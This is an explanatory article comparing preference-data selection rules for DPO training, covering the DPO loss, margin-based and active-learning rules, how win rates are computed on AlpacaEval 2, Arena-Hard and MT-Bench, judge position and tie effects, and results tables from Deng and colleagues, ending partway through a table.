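# Comparing ways of selecting preference data by win rate on chat benchmarks

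## What is being compared, and why by win rate?

Preference data selection means choosing which comparisons between texts to use when tuning a language model. Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Public collections contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Some pairs are near-ties, some are mislabelled, and every pair adds to the cost of labelling and training, so researchers have proposed many rules for picking a subset. They usually test a rule by training a model on the subset and reporting its win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed answer from another source.

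A concrete case comes from Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*. They took UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 pairs with prompts from many sources, and allowed themselves 6,000. They filled that budget in five ways:

- with pairs drawn at random;
- with pairs whose two responses had nearly the same score for semantic overlap;
- with pairs on which a separate scoring model saw the widest gap between the responses;
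- with pairs on which a small, already tuned language model implied the widest gap;
- with pairs on which both kinds of score showed a wide gap.

Then they trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset, and one more copy on all the pairs.

The policy is the model in training, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training begins from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Most papers call it the reference policy, which is easy to confuse with the reference response, the fixed answer that the policy's answer has to beat at evaluation.) The labeller marks the better response in each training pair, and may be a person, a language model or a reward model, which is a network that gives each response a numerical score. In one variant of UltraFeedback, for instance, a Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt,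 and a reward model called PairRM scored them to pick the best and the worst. The judge compares responses only after training. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge.

### The training loss

Nearly all the comparisons train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and compare the probability of each under the policy with its probability under the starting model:

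$$\rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\rho_w - \beta \log\rho_l\right)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_w$ is the factor by which the chosen response's probability has changed since training began, and $\rho_l$ is the corresponding factor for the rejected response. The logarithm of each ratio, multiplied by the constant $\beta$, is that response's implicit reward. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the chosen response is better, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is near 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training pairs.

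The formula comes from an older recipe, in which developers first fit a reward model and then maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy for that goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right).$$

Solving for the reward $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for drifting remains in the loss only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

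For data selection, the gradient matters more than the derivation. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this update is weighted by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. At the first step the policy equals the starting model, so every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response's implicit reward is 4 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is about 0.02 and the pair hardly changes the policy. If it is 4 lower, the weight is about 0.98. Pairs that contradict what the policy has already learned therefore get the largest weights, including mislabeled ones.

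### Rules for pairs that already have labels

A selection strategy is a rule for choosing which prompts, responses or pairs to train on. The simplest is random sampling, in which every pair is equally likely to be chosen. It takes almost no computation, and on average the sample has the same composition as the full dataset.

Most of the other rules for labelled pairs rest on the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If a reward model supplies the scores, the margin is external:

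$$m_{\text{ex}} = r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{ex}}(x,y_l).$$

If they come from the log-probabilities of a DPO-trained model, it is implicit:

$$m_{\text{im}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The models in the second formula need not be the ones researchers eventually want to train. Deng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs, and left out $\beta$ because it does not affect the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the two kinds of margin correlated only weakly. Pairs with high implicit margins had external margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones. However, implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model largely matched.

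Margins alone don't settle which pairs to keep. The argument for keeping pairs with wide positive margins is that their labels are probably right. Suppose a label reflects the true difference between two responses plus a random error. The error rarely flips the label when the difference is large, but makes it almost random when the difference is near zero. Deng and colleagues show that such errors shrink the learned reward towards zero, and that if the labels are pure noise, a reward that expresses no preference fits them well. Picking wide margins counteracts the shrinkage, partly because it also favours pairs whose error happened to point in the right direction. They concede that this can overshoot, because the learned reward can grow without limit when the data are perfectly separable, unless regularisation or early stopping limits it.

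The rival argument is that pairs with a near-zero gap are the valuable ones, because telling similar responses apart is the hard part of the task. The "low-gap" rule is based on this argument and keeps pairs whose responses have similar overlap scores. The disagreement is over whether a small gap indicates a subtle difference worth learning or a bad label. A dataset can contain both kinds of pair, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to distinguish them.

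Agreement among evaluators is one way to get more out of the scores. The combined rule of Deng and colleagues, which they call BeeS, clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the label is right. It then multiplies:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}.$$

Two sources at 0.9 combine to give 0.99. One at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.5, and lowering the second to 0.02 gives about 0.16, so a single low margin is enough to push a pair down the list. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the true preference. This is more plausible when one margin is external and the other implicit than when both are implicit margins from sibling models.

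### Rules for choosing what to label

All of these margins require a label that marks which response is the chosen one. When the labels do not exist yet and the budget is for buying them, the problem is called active learning. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) formalises it with a pool of unlabelled prompts and a small labelled set. In each round, the current model writes several responses per prompt, an acquisition function picks the top $M$ pairs, a labeller labels them, and the model trains on the enlarged set.

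Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built such a loop for DPO. In each round they sampled a few thousand prompts (4,000 openings of film reviews, or 2,048 Reddit posts to summarise), scored them, and had GPT-4 label 128 pairs. They then retrained the starting model on all the pairs labelled so far, assuming that labels cost more than computation. In *Less is More*, the data was already labelled, so using a subset saves training time rather than labelling, minus the time spent scoring the whole collection beforehand.

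Without labels a rule has to work from some measure of uncertainty. One candidate is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, which Muldrew and colleagues estimated from $N=8$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^{n}\mid x).$$

High entropy means that the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces in which the model writes), prompts that call for long answers will tend to score high as well. The other candidate is preference certainty, the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses regardless of sign:

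$$|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|.$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of response $y$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began.

Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Although the policy's implied preference is already strongest on these pairs, they reason that the policy learns a lot when the labeller contradicts that preference, because the pair then has a gradient weight near 1. If the labeller confirms the preference, the policy learns very little. When they inspected the selected pairs, they found many on which the policy was confidently wrong. The rule cannot rank pairs in the first round, because the policy and starting model are identical and every implicit reward is zero.

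*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) interprets the same signal more traditionally, treating a predicted preference probability near 0 or 1 as confidence. A learner that used its labels on doubtful cases would skip the pairs that Muldrew and colleagues seek out. "Uncertainty-based selection" therefore covers rules that can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses another variant, scoring candidates by the confidence interval around their estimated reward.

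Agreement can also be measured without labels. Xu and colleagues sample several answers to each question, compute the share that reach the same final answer, and send questions with a low share to the labeller. This method works only for tasks with a final answer to extract, such as mathematics problems.

Diversity rules aim for coverage and ignore uncertainty. They keep the item that is farthest from the items already kept, as measured in the model's internal representation. Such rules are rare in this literature. Xu and colleagues measure the distance from each new question to its nearest neighbours among questions with verified answers, but they use it to catch answers that are consistent and wrong. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) list diversity-based methods among those they did not test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

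### Why the loss does not settle it

Judging thousands of generated answers is slow and costs money. It would be simpler to compare the losses at the end of training, or to count how often each policy orders held-out pairs correctly.

Training loss doesn't work for comparing subsets because each model's loss is measured on different data. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell about as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, so backward preferences were about as easy to fit as sensible ones. Yet on UltraFeedback, with external margins, the resulting models had win rates of 26% and 91%, respectively.

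A common held-out set removes that flaw but leaves a deeper one, because the DPO loss can fall a long way without changing ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish this from reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, meaning that its log-probability has increased relative to the rejected response's since the start of training. If the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it has dropped below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.127 when $c=20$, or to 0.007 when $c=50$. In their main training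 run, DPO had corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point of lowest validation loss.

More importantly, neither accuracy tracks what the policy writes. Chen and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 prompts during that training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The test loss was still falling then, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop. They guess that pushing the margin too far from the starting model damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

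Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain how the loss can improve while the win rate falls. The loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, but the policy can write others. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with A better than B and B better than C, and the data contain only the pair A over B. The starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. After training, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. A is now three times as probable as B, so the loss has gone down and the pair is in the right order. But the policy gives the worst answer 60% of the time. It would win about 30% of comparisons against the starting model (ties counted as half), while an unchanged policy would win 50%. Sampling fresh responses throughout training would close this gap in coverage, but the loss still wouldn't be equivalent to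 a win rate, because it measures how well the policy's implied preferences match the real ones rather than how often people prefer its responses.

They also prove something stronger. Suppose an evaluation has to meet two conditions: for a single prompt and two fixed responses it must rise with the probability that the first is preferred, and it must weight prompts, policy answers and rival answers by how often each occurs. Then it has to take the form

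$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[h\left(p(y \succ y_0\mid x)\right)\right]$$

for some increasing function $h$. With $h$ left as the identity this is the ordinary win rate against the rival answers $y_0$. The theorem is a good reason for using a win rate of some sort. It does not say which prompts, which rival or whose preferences to use, and it covers only evaluations built on preferences alone. Xu and colleagues, whose problems have correct answers, simply report accuracy.

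Researchers were already using win rates before the theorem. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, they could measure the true reward directly, because a sentiment classifier served as that reward. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they reported win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge in place of people. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) calls this the standard metric where ground truth is missing. *MixDPO* (2026) also reports the policy's log-probability margin on human-labelled pairs, on the grounds that win rates vary with the judge and with how the answers are sampled. The margin is repeatable, but it is measured on given responses, so it has the blind spot shown in the A, B and C example.

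### From a subset to a reported number

What a comparison should deliver is the effect of the strategy on the quality of the policy's answers with everything else held fixed. If $Q$ is that quality and $\pi_s$ the policy that results from strategy $s$, the quantity is

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}[Q(\pi_s)] - \mathbb{E}[Q(\pi_{\text{random}})],$$

where the averages run over the accidents of training, including which random subset came up. Oh and colleagues designed their study along these lines. They kept the prompts, the starting model, the way of generating responses and the training budget the same, and varied the selection rule and the model that does the judging.

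Nobody observes $Q$. Five steps separate the selection strategy from the number in a results table, and the strategy directly affects only the first.

1. **Select.** The researchers apply each rule to the same pool and keep the same number of pairs. Chance already plays a part here, for example through the 2,000 random pairs behind an implicit margin.
2. **Train.** Each subset produces its own policy from the same starting model, with the same loss and settings. A seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a run, determines such things as the order of the data.
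3. **Generate.** The policy answers a set of test prompts. Its answers depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how far it strays from its most probable words: 0.7 for Deng and colleagues, 0.25 for Muldrew and colleagues.
4. **Judge.** A person or a model compares each answer with the reference response. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 both for this and as the labeller, so their win rates measure how well a strategy teaches GPT-4's own preferences.
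5. **Average.** Over $n$ prompts the win rate is $\hat W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_J(y_i \succ y_i^{\text{ref}}\mid x_i)$, where $p_J$ is the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer, or simply 1 or 0 if the judge only names a winner. Two strategies can reach the same average by winning on quite different prompts.

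## How is a win rate computed on a chat benchmark?

A chat benchmark fixes everything in the last three steps except the policy. It provides test prompts, a judge, a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into one number, and usually a set of reference responses. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are widely used, but their scores mean different things, and MT-Bench's score is usually not a win rate.

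### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval started as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes its fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. Most are fairly simple requests in English, such as "How did US states get their names?"

The policy first writes an answer of up to 2,000 tokens. The software then looks up the reference response to the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these responses once and the developers saved them, so every policy is compared with the same 805 responses. The software puts the two answers into a prompt in random order and asks the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, which is better. The judge must reply with a single token naming one of them. The software converts the probabilities that the judge gave to the possible replies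 into a probability that the policy's answer is better. This probability is the policy's score for the instruction, and the win rate is the average score over all 805 instructions.

With $f$ for the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer $y$ to the reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$, the score is

$$W = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(y,\,y^{\text{ref}},\,x)\right].$$

Dubois and colleagues point out two properties that make the win rate easy to interpret. A model scores 50 against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of x into 100 − x. For example, if a policy scores 30 against GPT-4 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo scores 70 against the policy.

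The first property holds because the software counts identical answers as half a win for each side. It holds exactly only for saved answers. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote 805 new answers with some randomness, its win rate would be near 50% but probably not exactly 50%.

The second property depends on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and prefers the policy's answer with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The policy's average over both orders is 0.6. The reference response gets 0.6 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, which averages to 0.4, so the two averages add up to 1. The bias cancels because each answer comes first once. But AlpacaEval asks the judge only once per prompt, so the policy gets either 0.8 or 0.4 on this prompt, and the bias cancels only on average over many prompts.

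A model's win rate depends heavily on the version of the benchmark. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 ranked the model's answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and each comparison counted as either a win or a loss. AlpacaEval switched to version 2 in January 2024, according to its documentation. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model has a win rate of 26.5% on the first version and 2.6% on the second. Since March 2024, the default score has been the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

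AlpacaEval 2 is still the current version in 2026, but it is rarely updated. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, the leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, and GPT-4.1 was added as an optional judge in August 2025. OpenTrain's *Length Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that, as of 2 August 2026, the code had not changed for 358 days.

The original judge, the GPT-4 Turbo release gpt-4-1106-preview, is a bigger problem because OpenAI is withdrawing it. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, noted that OpenAI's list gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date, although the model had already become unavailable on 26 March. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval*, a third-party implementation, still lists it as the default judge. The saved reference responses remain usable, but new studies need a different judge, and Klu warns that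 their results won't be comparable with the published leaderboard.

### Probabilities and hard votes

Many evaluations record only which answer the judge picked, so each prompt counts as 1 or 0. It is easy to assume that this gives roughly the same result as averaging probabilities. It need not, as five invented prompts and two policies show:

| Prompt | Policy A, probability | Policy A, vote | Policy B, probability | Policy B, vote |
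|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| **Win rate** | **40%** | **60%** | **63%** | **40%** |

Policy A wins three prompts narrowly and loses two badly, while policy B does the reverse. A leads by 20 points with hard votes, but B leads by 23 with probabilities. If A and B were trained on data chosen by two different selection strategies, the scoring rule would decide which strategy looked better.

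Hard votes measure how often the judge prefers the policy's answer, but they count a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99. Using the probabilities keeps that difference, but they measure how sure the judge is of its verdict, which is not quite the same as how much better the answer is. An answer that is only slightly better can still get 0.95, for instance if the other answer is identical except for one obvious mistake.

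### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) also compares each answer with a fixed reference response, but on harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt from 0 to 7 by checking it for seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

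The resulting 500 prompts are mostly well-defined technical problems. Game development and mathematical proofs score high on the seven qualities, and requests for flirty text messages score low. Li and colleagues concede that the qualities may bias the benchmark towards technical subjects. A selection strategy that mainly improves everyday conversation would be unlikely to raise the win rate much on this benchmark.

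The reference responses come from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, first writes its own solution and then grades the pair on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. It grades each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per policy at a cost of about $20.

If the five grades count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the policy, a slight win in one order and a tie in the other average to 0.625. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a published table of such judgments for 72 models, has a scale with steps of 0.125, as this kind of averaging would produce. A heavy defeat lowers the score more than a narrow one, so the result is closer to AlpacaEval's average of probabilities than to a count of hard votes.

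In April 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, presented the first version of Arena-Hard, v0.1, in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Version 2.0 followed in 2025, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges for version 2.0. Klu considers Arena-Hard better maintained than AlpacaEval. However, v0.1 and v2.0 scores aren't comparable because the two versions use different prompts and judges.

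### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

In the usual setup, GPT-4 scores the policy's answer in each turn from 1 to 10, without comparing it to another model's answer. The benchmark result is the average of the 160 scores. GPT-4 itself averaged 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model 2.61.

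This average can rank policies differently from a win rate. Suppose one policy scores 9, 9 and 2 on three questions and another scores 7 on all of them. The second has the higher average (7.0 against 6.7), but the first scores higher on two of the three questions. Scoring answers one at a time is convenient because it needs no reference response, and a new model doesn't have to be compared with every other one. But Zheng and colleagues note that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, and that the judge may miss small differences between two particular answers. A comparison of selection strategies has to detect such differences.

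MT-Bench also has a pairwise mode, in which the judge compares two full conversations and picks a winner or declares a tie. That mode does produce a win rate, so a paper that cites MT-Bench needs to state which mode it used. MT-Bench's question set is static, and Li and colleagues contrast this with Arena-Hard, which they meant to update often.

### Votes by people and the Bradley-Terry model

All three benchmarks are meant to approximate human preferences. The direct way to measure these is side-by-side annotation, where a person reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. AlpacaEval's developers paid 16 crowd workers to make about 17,700 such comparisons between 22 models and text-davinci-003. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected around 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers.

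Chatbot Arena gets its votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models that the site picks. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie or marking both as bad, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of more than 3 million votes.

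There is no common reference response on such a site. Each model faces its own mix of opponents and prompts, and winning 60% of votes against weak models is less impressive than winning 60% against strong ones. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, deal with the opponents by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that

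$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.1 in strength raises a model's chance to about 75%. Only differences in strength affect these probabilities, so one model's strength can be set to zero. The site then chooses the other strengths to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. It shows some pairs more often than others because votes on closely matched models are more informative. To compensate, it gives votes on rarely shown pairs more weight in the fit.

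The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has voted on. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. These multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Real preferences don't have to fit this pattern. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they bring different kinds of prompts, and no set of strengths can represent that. Chiang and colleagues note that the error margins can still be valid when the assumption fails, if one computes them with a robust formula.

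The DPO loss uses the same function, written as $\sigma$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes the two uses. On a voting site, the players are language models, and each is compared in thousands of games to estimate its strength. In preference training, each response is a separate player, and many responses appear in only one pair.

Arena-Hard also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but because it compares every policy with the same opponent, GPT-4-0314, each policy's fitted strength reproduces its observed win rate. The Bradley-Terry model becomes useful on Arena-Hard when it includes extra terms, for instance to adjust for style.

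Even when human preference is the target, putting every trained policy on Chatbot Arena is impractical because it would take too many votes. A modest study with five selection strategies, two starting models and three seeds produces 30 policies. Chiang and colleagues had about 8,000 votes per model on average, and the site was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At 8,000 votes each, 30 policies would need 240,000 votes, which is four to eight months of the whole site's traffic and about as many votes as it had collected in total by January 2024.

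Paid annotation is quicker but still expensive. AlpacaEval's developers report that 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours. At that rate, collecting one judgment on each of the 805 prompts for all 30 policies would cost about $7,200 and take about 240 hours. They report that a full AlpacaEval 2 run with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge costs under $10 and takes under three minutes, so evaluating all 30 policies would cost less than $300. Dubois and colleagues and Li and colleagues both conclude that live human voting is impractical for routine model development.

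### Temperature, length limits, order and ties

A win rate depends on both the policy and how it generates text. Sampling at temperature $T$ makes the probability of each next token proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. Suppose a policy gives one token 80% and the only alternative 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, which Deng and colleagues used, the alternative comes up 12% of the time. At 0.25, which Muldrew and colleagues used, it comes up 0.4% of the time. A higher temperature therefore makes answers more varied and gives them more chances to go wrong, and repeated evaluations of the same policy will differ more. AlpacaEval's developers warn that the score may change slightly for this reason when they regenerate a model's answers to verify a leaderboard entry. The obvious rule is to use one temperature for all policies, though it may suit some better than others,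 because training on different subsets can leave one policy with more sharply peaked probabilities than another.

The maximum response length determines where a long answer is cut off. AlpacaFarm, the research toolkit that AlpacaEval grew out of, limited responses to 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000, and its developers also regenerated the text-davinci-003 reference responses without a length limit. They caution that the old and new results are not comparable, even on unchanged prompts. A tight limit hurts policies that write long answers, because the judge sees those answers unfinished, while a loose limit lets these policies benefit if the judge favors long answers.

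The order in which a judge sees two answers matters because judges often favour one position. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first position on 75%. These pairs were deliberately hard, and the effect should be smaller when one answer is clearly better. But policies trained on different subsets of the same data can also write very similar answers. If the policy's answer were always shown first, the policy would win many comparisons because of position rather than quality.

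The benchmarks handle position bias in three ways. AlpacaEval picks an order at random, but the instruction determines the random choice, so every policy appears in the same position on the same prompt. A bias towards one position then affects any two policies similarly and should largely cancel when their win rates are compared. Arena-Hard has the judge compare the answers in both orders and uses both verdicts. In MT-Bench's pairwise mode, Zheng and colleagues also use both orders, but an answer wins only if it wins both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. On their set of similar answers, this rule would turn the 35% of pairs with inconsistent verdicts into ties.

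The way ties are counted can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses on 100 prompts, and policy B has 45 wins, 10 ties and 45 losses. If a tie counts as half a win, A has 55% and B has 50%. If the researchers drop the ties, A has 57% and B still has 50%. But if they report only outright wins as a share of all prompts, B ranks higher, with 45% to A's 40%. AlpacaEval counts identical answers as half a win. Zheng and colleagues note that their average win rates can be computed with or without ties. So a win rate from a paper's own pairwise evaluation is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of ties or the rule for counting them.

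## What have comparisons of selected, random and full datasets found?

Deng and colleagues compared selection strategies that each picked 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets in a smaller comparison and 6,000 in a larger one, and measured the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2. Their own rule, BeeS, came first or nearly first every time. Its margins over a random subset, the full set and the next best rule differ greatly.

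### How BeeS ranks a pair

BeeS needs an external and an implicit margin for every pair. The external margins came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward, which led the public ranking of reward models of its size. The implicit margins came from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on 2,000 random pairs. If $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the range to which BeeS clips a margin $m$, the rescaled number is

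$$p = \frac{\min(\max(m,L),U)-L}{U-L}.$$

Deng and colleagues set $L=-2$ for both kinds of margin and placed $U$ near the top of each distribution, where only a few outliers exceed it. Suppose $U$ is 8 for both. A margin of 7 then becomes 0.9, a margin of 4 becomes 0.6 and a margin of 0 becomes 0.2. In the product formula, a pair with margins of 7 and 0 scores 0.69, the same as a pair with margins of 4 and 4. A pair with one margin at or below −2 scores zero, unless the other margin reaches $U$, in which case the formula is undefined.

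These numbers aren't true probabilities. A margin of 0 should become 0.5, because the label is then as likely to be right as wrong, but in this example it becomes 0.2. This matters little for selection, which uses only the ranking, but the choice of $L$ and $U$ affects which pairs are selected.

### Two thousand pairs from three datasets

The three datasets were TL;DR (about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts), HH (about 86,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs). Every run started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the answers to 400 test prompts each for TL;DR and HH. For UltraFeedback, it compared answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an old and fairly weak model, which is why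 many of the win rates exceed 80%.

| Pairs kept | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External margin, widest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, widest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
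| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Overlap gap, widest | 1.75 | 11.25 | 72.05 |
| Overlap gap, near zero | 41.25 | 90.00 | 83.60 |
| Overlap gap, most negative | 55.25 | 64.50 | 54.53 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full set | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Neither margin is reliable alone. Training on the pairs with the widest implicit margins gave the best policy on HH but lost to random pairs by almost 16 points on TL;DR. The widest external margins did well on TL;DR and UltraFeedback but fell slightly below random on HH, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the reward model judging a kind of text it had not learned to score. BeeS did not fall below random on any of the three datasets. It beat the better single margin by 17 points on TL;DR and by half a point on UltraFeedback, but lost to the implicit margin by two points on HH.

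The full set did surprisingly badly. A policy trained on 2,000 random pairs beat one trained on the full set by nearly ten points on TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs, and by about two on UltraFeedback. The extra pairs clearly helped only on HH. A selected subset that beats the full set may therefore do so because it is small rather than because of how its pairs were selected. Full-set training also takes many more steps, which further complicates the comparison.

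Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, by 3 to 10 points, whichever model was used to compute the margins. However, pairs with a near-zero *overlap* gap did better than random pairs on HH and slightly better on UltraFeedback. Selecting for a small gap in one score evidently yields different pairs than selecting for a small gap in another.

### Six thousand pairs on AlpacaEval 2

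The larger comparison used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The Base version had undergone only supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset, while Meta had already tuned the Instruct version for conversation. Each version was trained on UltraFeedback and on Llama-UltraFeedback, the variant with answers from a Llama model. Each cell below gives the LC win rate, then the raw win rate.

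| Dataset and model | Starting model | Random | Low-gap | Widest external margin | Widest implicit margin | BeeS | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 12.33 / 10.96 | 13.93 / 11.40 | 16.61 / 14.81 | 19.33 / 17.80 | 19.53 / 19.09 | 17.32 / 15.30 |
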